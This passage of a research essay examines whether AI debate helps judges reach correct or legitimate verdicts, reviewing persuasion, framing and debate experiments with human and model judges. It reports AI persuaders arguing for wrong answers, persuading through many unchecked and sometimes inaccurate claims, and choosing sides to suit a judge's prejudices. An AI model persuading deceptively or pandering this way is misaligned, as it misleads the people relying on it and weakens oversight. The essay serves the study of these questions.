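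The advocates also argued differently when they had an opponent. Rahman and colleagues used two AI models to classify the advocates' tactics. The advocates presented conflicting evidence in about 67% of debates and in 43% to 56% of consultancies. They pointed out inconsistencies or fallacies in 7% to 8% of debates and almost never in consultancies. These differences violate the additive test's assumption that judges hear the same arguments in both conditions.

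Any net advantage the right answer had may also come partly from the sources. The researchers gave the advocates reliable pages supporting the true version of each claim and misinformation supporting the false one. Reliable pages were plentiful, but finding misinformation often required a targeted search of untrustworthy sites. This is partly an advantage of truth, since true claims leave more evidence. But if most web pages on a subject contained the same mistake, the same procedure would favour the wrong answer.

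### Honest and deceptive persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) provides a second set of results on one-sided persuasion. In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some worked alone, while the others chatted about each question with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the software randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

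A smaller follow-up used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasting questions with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. No quiz taker heard two opposing persuaders, so the last two columns are calculated from the results rather than observed.

| Persuader | Alone | Persuader for the right answer | Persuader for the wrong answer | Sum in log odds | Predicted for debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
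| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | +0.06 | 71.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | +0.03 | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | −0.29 | 69.6% |

The two movements almost exactly offset each other, both for human persuaders and for Claude. Claude was much more persuasive, with an average push of 0.67 in log odds compared with 0.38 for people, but its extra skill worked about equally well in both directions. This symmetry is a premise of the cancellation argument, but in the tournament by Khan and colleagues, the truth advantage grew with persuasiveness. Two Claude persuaders arguing against each other should leave these quiz takers about where they would have been alone, unless the debate has an effect of its own.

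DeepSeek's sum is negative, so we would expect two DeepSeek persuaders to lower accuracy by almost six points. The three sums have rough standard errors between 0.16 and 0.18, so none of them differs clearly from zero. Liu, Salvi and colleagues point out that people working alone already got at least 70% right, which left less room for honest persuaders to raise accuracy than for deceptive ones to lower it. Converting to log odds doesn't fully correct for this, because some quiz takers will answer carelessly whatever the persuaders say.

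The questions varied widely in difficulty, from whether the author of *1984* was called Orwell or Orchard to whether the S&P 500 would close higher on a later day, so the pooling problem applies here too. The forecasting questions add another problem because the persuaders didn't know the answers either. Liu, Salvi and colleagues told Claude to treat the outcome it thought more likely as correct. When Claude guessed wrong, its "honest" persuasion led people to the wrong answer and its "deceptive" persuasion to the right one, which blurs the difference between the two conditions.

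Still, it makes sense that truth had little advantage in these chats, because the persuaders had no verified quotations, the quiz takers weren't allowed to search the web, and the exchanges were short. Claude typically wrote about 70 words per question and human persuaders about 14. The linguistic analysis suggests that Claude was more persuasive than people partly because it used more words such as "definitely" and "completely", which work equally well for true and false answers. That analysis was exploratory, and such words may simply accompany something else that persuades people.

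Human persuaders were equally effective throughout the quiz, but Claude became less persuasive. The share of people who followed it when it argued for a wrong answer fell by about 1.6 points with each question, but did not fall significantly when it argued for a right one. People who had confidently held on to a right answer against Claude's advice followed it less often afterwards (60.5%, compared with 72.6%). A consultant's persuasiveness therefore depends on what the judge has already seen that consultant do. It shrinks over repeated sessions, so an additive test that uses experienced judges for one condition and new ones for another will mix this learning with the effect of the contest. In a debate, a judge who catches one advocate lying can also start to trust the other, which can't happen in two separate consultancies.

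## What people conclude when they hear both sides of a policy question

Unlike those quiz questions, policy questions such as whether a town should limit new building or let an extremist group hold a rally have no answer key. But researchers can measure whether people who hear two opposing messages end up with the same opinions they would have had after hearing neither. Political scientists have done this since the early 2000s, using short messages instead of AI advocates.

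A frame is a message that stresses one consideration as the important one for an issue. Klar, Robison and Druckman (2012), in *Political Dynamics of Framing*, argue that the frames politicians and other elites choose are important in shaping public opinion. For example, a local news report can present a Ku Klux Klan rally as a free-speech issue or as a disruption of public order. In an experiment, people who saw the free-speech version expressed more tolerance for the Klan than people who saw the public-order version. The reports changed how important public order seemed to people, but not how readily either consideration came to mind.

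A frame can therefore move opinion without supplying any new facts. Suppose a woman rates the rally +8 for free speech and −6 for public order, and gives free speech a weight of *w* between 0 and 1. Her overall view is 8*w* − 6(1 − *w*), which is +1 with equal weights. A free-speech frame that raises *w* to 0.75 moves her to +4.5, and a public-order frame that lowers it to 0.25 moves her to −2.5. Each frame moves her by 3.5, and if she hears both and returns to equal weights, she is back at +1.

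Suppose she cares much more about free speech and starts with a weight of 0.8, which puts her at +5.2. If the two frames only offset each other, she stays there. But if she takes equal time as a sign that the two considerations deserve equal weight, her weight falls to 0.5 and she drops to +1. That change doesn't correct anything, because a weight of 0.8 isn't a mistake and neither position is closer to the truth, as one could be on a factual question.

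### Equal and unequal frames

Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault ran an early test of competing frames in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004). Most earlier experiments had shown people a single frame, whereas politicians usually face opponents who frame the issue differently. They chose issues that were important, long-standing and contested by both sides. In an experiment on government spending for people who are badly off, some participants heard that the spending would help people get ahead, some that it would mean higher taxes, and some heard both. A second experiment set free speech against the risk of violence at an extremist group's rally.

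People who heard one frame tended to follow it. When people heard both, the effect of framing disappeared and their answers depended on their general political principles. This is close to what we would expect if opposing persuasion cancels out. It also counts against the idea that people merely became unsure, since that would have weakened the link between their principles and their answers.

But people can return to their principles without returning to an earlier answer. Someone who has never thought about welfare spending may learn which policy suits her principles only by hearing the two arguments. Participants gave their opinions only after hearing the frames, so the experiment can't show whether a person recovered an old view or worked out a new one.

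The opposing frames in that study were also about equally persuasive. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, examined what happens when opposing frames differ in strength. They tested adults and college students on two issues, the management of urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They classified each frame as strong or weak using effectiveness ratings they had collected from other people. On urban growth, for example, preserving open space was a strong argument for limits, and economic cost was a strong argument against them. A weak argument against limits was that voters lack the competence to decide such matters.

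Two strong frames on opposite sides tended to cancel each other out. When a strong frame met a weak one, opinion moved toward the strong one. Chong and Druckman also varied how often people saw a frame and found that strength mattered more than repetition. They concluded that competition changes the influence of framing but doesn't eliminate it.

The ratings measured how compelling people found a frame, not whether it was sound. The argument that voters lack the competence to plan a city may well be true, but it counts as weak if people don't like it. Chong and Druckman warn in *Framing Theory*, a review from the same year, that strong frames need not be intellectually or morally better and can rest on exaggerations or outright lies. So the victory of strong frames over weak ones fits an ease advantage as well as it fits better-founded arguments winning. We can infer only that one side had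 a net advantage, and that people's reactions to each frame separately were enough to predict which side.

### When the two sides speak at different times

In those experiments, people heard both sides in one sitting. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated the messages by days or weeks. The messages were about urban growth and the Patriot Act, the American anti-terrorism law of 2001. Competing messages that arrived together cancelled each other out, as before. When time passed between them, most people gave more weight to the later one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who had thought carefully about the first message held on to the opinion they had formed and gave too little weight to what came later.

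A small calculation shows why offsetting fails in both cases. Suppose the first message moves someone by *p*, and only a share *f* of that movement remains when an equally strong opposing message arrives. The person ends up at

*b* + *fp* − *p* = *b* − (1 − *f*)*p*.

If half of the first message's effect has faded, the net effect is half of the second message's effect. The two cancel completely only when *f* is 1. If someone resists the second message, its effect is smaller, and the net effect favors the first side.

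Surveys that include counterarguments show that the latest message can easily change people's answers. James Gibson, Paul Sniderman and others have asked people for an opinion and then, in the same interview, presented an argument against it. Across surveys in the United States, Russia, South Africa, Denmark and Canada, between a third and a half of respondents changed their position on average, although the share ranged from a tenth to three-fifths. Recency can't be the only reason, because everyone heard the opposing argument last, yet people who initially tolerated unpopular groups were more likely to switch than people who didn't.

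An AI debate presents both cases within minutes, so the first case's effect has little time to fade before the second is heard, though speaking order can still matter. Fading would have more effect on someone who asks one AI system about a tax in March and hears the opposite case from another in June.

### Arguments people already know

People who hear both sides of a policy question and don't change their minds may have heard the arguments before, so their unchanged views don't necessarily mean that the arguments cancelled out. James Druckman and Thomas Leeper call this earlier exposure pretreatment in *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments* (2012). An argument that reached the public before an experiment may already have had its effect, in which case hearing it again changes little. They presented one study in which they controlled what participants heard beforehand and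 another in which the pretreatment came from real events. In both, what happened before the experiment affected the results.

The difference shows up in conditions where people hear only one side. The figures below are invented and give the change in agreement with a policy, where agreement is rated from 0 to 100.

| What people already know | Case for only | Case against only | Both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
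| Neither case | +12 | −12 | 0 |
| Both cases | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| The case for | +1 | −12 | −11 |

The first two rows have the same result in the last column, but only the first involves any persuasion that could cancel out. A debate about the death penalty could therefore leave judges unmoved because they had already heard all its arguments many times. An experimenter who ran only the debate and an unaided condition couldn't tell whether this had happened or opposing persuasion had cancelled out.

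The bottom row is more misleading. Both cases are equally persuasive to someone who knows neither, yet the debate moves people eleven points toward the policy's opponents. The opponents gain because the audience hasn't heard their arguments before, not because those arguments are better or naturally more appealing. At another time, or in another country, the supporters' arguments could be the less familiar ones, and the debate could move people toward the supporters instead.

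Obscure topics reduce this problem. Judges in the debates about mirror-image molecules had probably heard little about the subject beforehand, and nobody outside the experiment could have discussed the hidden science-fiction stories with the judges. But judges will almost certainly be familiar with moral and policy questions that matter to the public.

### What an average can hide

After hearing both sides, people can return to their own earlier view, move toward the midpoint, or all move in one direction. Only a return to their earlier view is cancellation in the sense used so far. Consider an audience in which half the people support a policy at 75 out of 100 and the other half oppose it at 25:

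| After hearing both sides | Supporters | Opponents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People return to their earlier view | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| People move halfway to the midpoint | 62.5 | 37.5 | 50 |
| Everyone moves 8 points toward support | 83 | 33 | 58 |
| The camps move 10 points apart | 85 | 15 | 50 |

Three of these four outcomes leave the average at 50. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the arguments cancelled out in all three, although in one people gave up half of their convictions and in another they became more extreme.

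Movement to the midpoint can also look like a victory for one side. If supporters had made up 70% of the audience and everyone had moved halfway to the midpoint, the average would have fallen from 60 to 55. The opponents' case would have seemed more persuasive, but the average would have fallen only because there were more supporters than opponents.

Comparing each person's answers before and after avoids both mistakes. The extended model used earlier for judges who become unsure works here too:

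final view = 50 + *k*(first view − 50) + *n*,

where *n* is the net advantage of one side. If *k* is below 1, people have moved toward the midpoint, and if *n* isn't zero, they have moved together toward one side. People's first answers also contain some chance variation, which makes *k* look smaller than it is, so the estimate needs a comparison group that answers twice without hearing any arguments.

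*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), an experiment on views about the death penalty, suggests that *k* can even exceed 1. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and one finding that it didn't. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they introduced the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method came with which result, so that neither conclusion always had the better evidence.

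The students judged whichever study agreed with them to be better conducted and more convincing. After seeing equal evidence on both sides, supporters and opponents each said they had moved further toward their own side. But the students reported these changes themselves, and people may misremember or exaggerate how much their views have changed. Lord, Ross and Lepper had also chosen students with firm opinions, so a less committed audience might respond differently.

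False balance moves people in the opposite direction. Journalists create it when they give two sides equal space even though nearly all experts agree with one of them. Derek Koehler tested its effects in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). He told participants exactly how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side.

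People who read the two comments thought there was less agreement among the experts overall, and distinguished less clearly between issues the experts agreed on and issues that divided them. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even on the issues with a strong consensus. They could see the full count, which was enough information to correct the impression the comments left.

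Koehler measured what people thought the experts believed, not what people themselves believed about the policy. But a debate also gives both sides equal room, even when one side has much stronger reasons. A judge could take this as evidence that the question is close and move toward the midpoint before weighing any arguments. That shift might help if the judge's first view was a guess, but if the view was well founded, it makes the judgment worse even when neither advocate is more persuasive than the other.

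### How far one AI advocate moves people

Most framing experiments use a paragraph or two of text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found in a series of preregistered experiments that conversation with an AI system moves people a good deal further. Participants rated their agreement with a stance on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

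| Persuader | Shift toward the stance, compared with control |
|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | 13.9 points |

Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the issues, and those who received coaching had practised against the AI that beat them.

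The AI's advantage came largely from the amount of information it gave. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the conditions, the average number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). Unlike Claude in the quiz experiment, the AI here used fewer emphatic words than people did, and adjusting for these words didn't reduce its lead.

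If volume matters that much, equal word limits may do more to balance a debate than equal skill. The AI lost 4.2 points when the limits cut its claims to about a third, or roughly 2.6 points for each halving. This estimate is crude because the speed and length of the messages also changed. But it suggests that an advocate with twice as many claims to make as its opponent would keep a small net advantage, whether or not those claims were true.

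Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or invented things. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. An opponent could have objected to the false claims, which is the best reason to expect debate to do more than cancel out each side's persuasion. But participants who can't recognise false claims may also fail to recognise false objections.

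Nobody argued against the stances in these experiments, so they measured persuasion in only one direction. The debaters had also voted for the stances they expected to argue most persuasively. An AI system defending the opposite position might therefore have moved people less than 13.9 points, and a debate on these issues could have left the chosen stance with a considerable net advantage. Using the same model on both sides wouldn't guarantee equal persuasion either. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI developers could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

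The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months in the conversations the researchers could follow up. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. If a second AI had then argued the other side with the same initial effect, and the effects added up, the net shift would have been 11 points toward the second AI's side. So people who hear opposing advocates months apart get little of the protection that debate offers.

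Even so, a push of about 14 points makes a lone consultant a poor baseline on policy questions. For example, a consultant might address 100 people who are evenly divided on a policy, converting 48% of its opponents and losing none of its supporters, whichever side it argues. Then 74 people end up in favour if it is assigned to argue for the policy and 26 if it is assigned to argue against, so the majority depends on which side it is randomly assigned. A debate that left the group evenly divided would look far more trustworthy, even though it taught nobody anything.

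The problem is worse on policy questions than on factual ones, where even a consultant who always persuades can only lower accuracy to 50%. Without an answer key, a researcher has to measure something else, such as how far people move from their unaided view, and that distance has no comparable limit. Suppose each advocate pushes people 14 points on average, but the side that is easier to argue for has a net advantage of 5. The two consultancies then move people 16.5 points one way and 11.5 the other, or 14 on average, while debate moves them 5. Debate looks almost three times as good as consultancy, even though it has moved the whole audience toward the easier side. Comparing debate with unaided judgment would reveal that 5-point shift.

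## AI debates on moral questions, and what can stand in for correctness

A researcher can measure how far a debate shifts people's views on a moral or policy question, but needs something more to judge whether the shift was an improvement. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports AI debates on questions without an answer key, and its results show that the verdicts alone can settle little.

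The researchers began with 300 questions. Most came from MoralChoice, a collection of clear-cut and ambiguous moral scenarios. The rest were moral dilemmas from psychology research and contentious questions such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models, all now outdated (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), answered each question five times, and the researchers treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer.

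The four models then argued before a weaker one, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had to pick one of two answers. Each debater made three speeches of about 200 words. In simultaneous debates, neither debater saw the other's latest speech before writing its own. In sequential debates, the second speaker could read and answer the first speaker's latest speech. In consultancy, the judge questioned a single model, and every model argued both sides of every question.

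### Why the same side kept winning

Each question came up many times with different advocates, and the judge usually chose the same side:

| | Verdicts per question | Average agreement | Agreement from coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 63.7% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61.3% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58.1% |

The last column is a new calculation, which assumes that agreement means the share of verdicts for whichever side won more often. That fits the published scale of 50% to 100%. Even a judge who flips coins will usually favour one side slightly by luck, and this raises agreement more over 8 verdicts than over 24. The unequal numbers of repeats therefore inflate consultancy's score more than debate's. When the agreement expected from coin flips is subtracted, debate's lead in consistency grows from seven or eight points to eleven or twelve.

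All three explanations of debate's success can account for this pattern.

- If persuasion cancels, the judge has its own view of each question and returns to it after hearing two opposed debaters. A lone consultant pulls it away from that view half the time, so its verdicts vary more.
- If better-founded arguments win, the same side has the stronger case in every debate, and the judge recognises it whoever presents it.
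- If ease wins, the same side is more appealing in every debate. Carro and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. They had both models argue both sides because some positions may be easier to defend, particularly in clear-cut moral scenarios.

Carro and colleagues do not report the judge's unaided answers, which would help distinguish between these explanations. They conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role, but they infer those beliefs from the consistency of its verdicts, which is the result that needs explaining. Asking the judge each question five times, as they did with the debaters, would have taken only 725 short queries.

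The log-odds model gives weak evidence that the judge had opinions of its own. In the model, a judge's own lean counts in full in both debate and consultancy, while each consultant delivers only half of a side's net advantage. If the judge had no lean and all the questions were alike, 85% agreement in debate would require a net advantage of 1.73, and agreement in consultancy could not exceed about 72%, even allowing for luck. Agreement in consultancy was actually 77.7%. A judge with a lean of 1.73, no net advantage on either side and a push of 1.33 would produce 85% and 78%. However, a mixture of very lopsided questions and close ones could produce the same figures without any lean.

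The debaters' skill mattered too, although Carro and colleagues write that it had minimal influence on the verdicts. If the same side won no matter who defended it, every model would win exactly half of its debates, because each argued both sides. In simultaneous debates, o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 80% of the time, so the less favoured side must have won at least 30% of the verdicts in that pairing. The same calculation for all six pairings gives an average of at least 14%. The less favoured side won 15.5% of verdicts in total, so mismatched debaters may have caused nearly all of the inconsistency, and the same side might have won almost every time if the debaters had been evenly matched.

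### Arguing for and against a belief

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, in both debate and consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the premise that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

But the judge probably shared many of the debaters' beliefs. In one scenario, someone offers a court judge a large bribe to let a guilty defendant go. In another, a personal trainer could invent qualifications to impress a client. A debater arguing its own view that bribery is wrong will do well before a judge who agrees, even if sincerity adds nothing to its arguments. To tell whether sincerity helps, we would need results on questions where the debater and the judge disagree.

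The researchers also had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare the arguments each debater had written for and against its own belief on the same question. It rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The debaters were therefore more persuasive when defending their beliefs, even though those arguments were rated lower. If the ratings reflect merit, this is evidence against the idea that better-founded arguments win. It makes it more likely that the judge already leaned towards that side or that the debaters found it easier to argue. However, a clear argument with many examples can still be unsound. Carro and colleagues suggest that the difference resembles human lying, which takes effort and often produces longer and more elaborate stories, though they doubt how far the comparison extends to AI.

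Another part of the study bears on Roger's proposal to let a consultant choose its side. The researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief, such as a vindictive person who favors vigilante justice, and asked the model to choose a side to defend. All four models chose the side opposing their own beliefs far more often than when they were told nothing about the judge. On a moral question, the easiest side to argue may be the one the judge already holds, and open consultancy would then confirm the judge's prejudices.

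### Speaking first and speaking last

Speaking order can give one side a net advantage unrelated to its case. Each pair of models in the 2025 experiment held 290 sequential debates, so the second speaker would have won about 145 if order had no effect. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more. The second speaker gets an extra chance to attack and makes the final speech, which the opponent can't answer.

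Older results with model judges are similar. *Debatrix* (2024) reports that GPT-4, judging tournament debates with four teams, always picked one of the two teams that spoke in the second half, usually the last one. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 favoured whichever side agreed with the motion, even after the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the two sides. Rewording a motion from "allow the rally" to "ban the rally" could therefore change who wins.

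Liu and colleagues found the opposite with human judges, who favored the first speaker. In their debates about detective stories, judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Assuming the two orders were equally common, the first speaker won about 61% of the debates. That is 11 points above an even split, a larger effect than the 8.6 points from rhetorical tricks. In the 72 debates without any tricks, accuracy was 75% when the right side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second. People may settle on the first explanation they hear, while models give more weight to the last argument, but the experiments also differed in their questions and formats.

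Researchers can balance the speaking order across an experiment, as both teams did. But someone who consults a single debate to make a decision sees only one order, and without an answer key they can't tell an order effect from a better case. Running the debate again with the speakers reversed would expose the effect. Simultaneous speeches remove the extra chance to reply, but one speech still appears above the other on the page. Khan and colleagues found that both people and GPT-4-Turbo favoured answers in certain positions.

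### Neutral until they have to judge

If opposing persuasion cancels out, a judge who is undecided before a debate should still be undecided afterwards. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, ranging from policy controversies and moral dilemmas to matters of taste. It tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge in the moral debates above. Each model first answered the questions directly and could call a question debatable. Two copies of the model then debated for three rounds, and a third copy could pick a winner or declare a tie.

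On 100 policy controversies, Claude 3.5 Haiku was neutral 90% of the time when asked directly but only 11% of the time when judging a debate. The other four models also took sides more often when judging debates on these questions, although a small Llama model still declared a tie in 64% of them.

This effect didn't require an exchange between debaters. Radharapu and colleagues also had models compare two short written cases, much like paired monologues. Claude 3.5 Haiku was neutral on about 1% of the policy controversies, and GPT-4o on 18%, compared with 28% after a debate. Apparently, having to compare two cases made the models take sides, and a full debate made them slightly more willing to declare a tie on these questions.

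This counts against a simple return to the unaided view, at least if the unaided view is what the model says when asked. But what it says depends heavily on the options. Radharapu and colleagues also put the questions to GPT-4o without mentioning a neutral option:

| Type of question | Asked directly, neutral option offered | Asked directly, no option mentioned | After debate, tie allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
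| Policy controversies | 94% | 78% | 28% |
| Matters of taste | 97% | 89% | 62.5% |
| Moral dilemmas | 84% | 30% | 30% |
| Conduct in everyday life | 73% | 21% | 20.5% |
| Questions with conflicting evidence online | 85% | 31% | 34.5% |

In the last three rows, GPT-4o was neutral about as often after a debate as when it answered freely, so the apparent loss of neutrality there may come from removing the invitation to be neutral. In the first two rows, debate made it take sides much more often by either comparison. Even where the percentages match, the model may not have returned to its earlier views, because it may have been neutral about different questions.

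The debate judge also had a different task. A person can think that assisted dying is debatable and still think that one speaker argued better. The judge's instructions defined a tie as two answers that are equally correct or equally incorrect, a stricter condition than being debatable. Two advocates rarely perform equally well, so some verdicts would favor one side even if neither had an advantage on average.

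Radharapu and colleagues found that how often a judge declared a tie hardly changed when different models debated. They conclude that judges keep their initial stance whoever debates. The steady rate of ties doesn't establish this, because a judge could declare just as many ties while reversing its verdict on half of the other questions.

A judge that claims to be neutral may also favor one answer in a way that shows only when it has to choose. The researchers noticed several habits in the models' verdicts, such as preferring to save more lives in moral dilemmas and answering "no" when scientific results are mixed. A debate might therefore return the judge to a view it would not have stated. Testing for cancellation requires giving the unaided judge the same question and choices as in the debate.

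### Replacing the answer key

The most serious danger with any substitute for an answer key is that a bias shared by most people could satisfy it.

Suppose neither answer to a policy question is better supported, but almost everyone finds answer A easier to accept, which gives it an ease advantage of 1 in log odds. A good substitute for correctness would give debate no credit for moving people toward A.

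| Substitute | What the researcher would see | Can the shared bias satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between judges who began opposed | Groups that began at 62% and 38% for A end at 82% and 62% | Yes |
| The judge's own view after long reflection | The judge still prefers A | Yes, unless reflection removes the bias |
| Expert consensus | The experts prefer A | Yes, if they share the bias |
| Low-ambiguity moral cases | Verdicts are right in cases where the right answer is also the easier one to argue | Yes |
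| Planted errors | Judges overlook more errors in the case for A than in the case for B | No, if both cases contain equally serious errors |
| Results of deliberative polls | Poll participants also move toward A | Yes, if they share the bias |

#### Agreement, reflection and expertise

If people who began on opposite sides come to agree, that can at least rule out pure cancellation, but researchers have to check that both groups end up on the same side and not just nearer the middle.

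Discussion can make agreement among judges less informative, because judges who were right may be talked out of their view. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, when panels made up of copies of one model discussed a debate, judges in the minority gave way more often if they were right than if they were wrong. This happened even when the judges who were right had reported more confidence. The pattern reversed in panels of different models.

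Long reflection is an attractive standard because it relies on the judge's own opinion. A debate succeeds if it moves her toward the opinion she would reach after weeks of reading and thought. But finding out what that opinion is would take a lot of time and money, and the answer may depend on what she happens to read first. Reflection also can't be relied on to remove the blind spots of a whole society, since educated people with time to think still defended slavery.

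Expert consensus works best for the factual part of a question. If economists agree about how a rent cap affects new building, a debate that moves people away from that view has gone wrong. But expertise in economics doesn't settle how to weigh a current tenant's security against a newcomer's chance of finding a flat. Specialists in ethics also disagree on the most disputed moral questions, so researchers can't use expert consensus where they most need a standard.

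#### Clear cases and planted errors

Low-ambiguity moral cases come closest to having an ordinary answer key. For example, hardly anyone thinks the trainer should invent qualifications. But judges already know this. A judge who is right 95% of the time unaided would reach 98% with a truth advantage of 1, a gain only a large experiment could detect. With a disadvantage of the same size, the judge would fall to 87.5%. It is therefore easier to detect harm from debate in these cases than benefit.

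They also tend to give the right side the better arguments and the more appealing position. A more informative set would include clear cases where the wrong answer is easier to defend, perhaps because the benefits of a wrongful act are vivid and its victims are anonymous. Even then, success on clear cases might not carry over to hard ones, where both sides protect something of value.

A researcher who doesn't know which answer is right can still plant a known error in one side's case, such as a false statistic or an invalid inference, then check whether the opponent points it out and whether the judge gives the flawed case less credit. In a debate about a carbon tax, for instance, an advocate might cite an invented fall in employment, or argue that this tax will fail because some taxes do.

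Researchers can also measure bias by putting the same kind of error into both cases, in separate debates. Suppose judges catch 70% of the errors in the case against the tax and 40% of those in the case for it. Debate then helps them reject bad arguments, but it also lets a favoured conclusion get less scrutiny.

This method only tests whether judges can recognise faulty evidence or reasoning. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so a judge who rejects the invented employment figure should not automatically favour the tax. Planted errors may also be easier to find than the ones a skilled debater would choose. The method has little to offer when two people accept the same facts and make no mistakes in reasoning, but care about different things.

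### Using deliberative polls as a standard

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts. They then repeat the survey. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method to find out what the public would think with more time and information.

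*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used these polls to assess the influence of AI systems. People who disagree about the right policy might still agree that the polls are a fair way to change someone's mind. If conversations with an AI system move people in the same directions as the polls did, its influence is at least provisionally acceptable.

The team took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on topics including taxes, benefits, voting rules, energy and chatbot behaviour. They recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of twelve topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, for about ten minutes on average. The rest chatted with it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after the conversation.

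On a 0-to-10 scale, individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the conversations (p = 0.02 for the political proposals and 0.01 for the chatbot ones). The team found no such association among people who had talked about travel, so merely answering twice or using a chatbot doesn't explain the association. The six models had very similar effects.

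The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not shrink in the conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than fellow citizens with opposing views to tell people what they want to hear, but they didn't test this explanation. A benchmark based only on average shifts would miss the difference in party gaps, since two processes can move the public equally far in the same direction and differ in whether they bring opponents closer together.

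These models acted as discussion partners and had no instructions to defend a side, so the experiment doesn't compare debate with consultancy. A researcher could judge both by whether they shift people's views in the same direction as the poll. If a consultancy moved people up or down according to the assigned side while a debate moved them in the same direction as the poll, the debate would look better. Cancellation alone could not produce an association with the poll's shifts.

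But an ease advantage could produce such an association. Participants in a deliberative poll also hear competing cases, and they may respond to the same vivid example or comforting slogan as someone who reads an AI debate. The poll's results would then contain the bias that the researcher wants to detect. Better information could just as well move both groups in the same direction, so the researcher can't tell from the association alone which of the two produced it.

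Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials and that nobody can make this choice completely neutrally. The polls come from one country and go out of date, so the team left out issues such as immigration. An AI system might also give people better information than the poll did, in which case differing from the poll would count in the system's favour. For these reasons, the team advises against training models to match the polls and recommends investigating large differences one by one.

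### If there is no correct answer

All of these substitutes treat the missing answer key as a practical problem. A more radical view is that some value questions have no correct answer. Radharapu and colleagues define their questions as having more than one valid answer, which is easy to accept for some, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. They recognise that people may disagree about which questions belong in the collection. One is whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, which many people would call a question of fact.

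Someone can think that a moral question has no answer that is correct for everyone and still think that some arguments about it are better than others. Whether a town should limit new building may be such a question, but a claim about how the limits would affect rents can be false, and a conclusion can fail to follow from a person's values. On these questions, debate would have a truth advantage if it helped judges reject false claims and work out what their own values support. An ease advantage would mean that debate persuades judges through appeals they would reject if they understood how those appeals worked.

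Cancellation also looks better on this view. A debate that protects a well-informed person from one-sided advice and leaves her opinion unchanged hasn't failed, because there was no correct answer to lead her to. But if her opinion rests on a false belief about rents, a debate that leaves it unchanged has still failed.

The question of whether truth wins therefore becomes a question of which changes of mind are legitimate. For Hewitt and colleagues, legitimacy depends on the process, which should expose people to opposing views and change their minds through reasons they endorse. Two judges with different values could then properly reach opposite verdicts after the same good debate. Growing agreement would be encouraging on a question of fact, but on a moral question it might be a sign that one judge had been led to set aside a value they had good reason to keep.

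## An experiment that would separate the explanations

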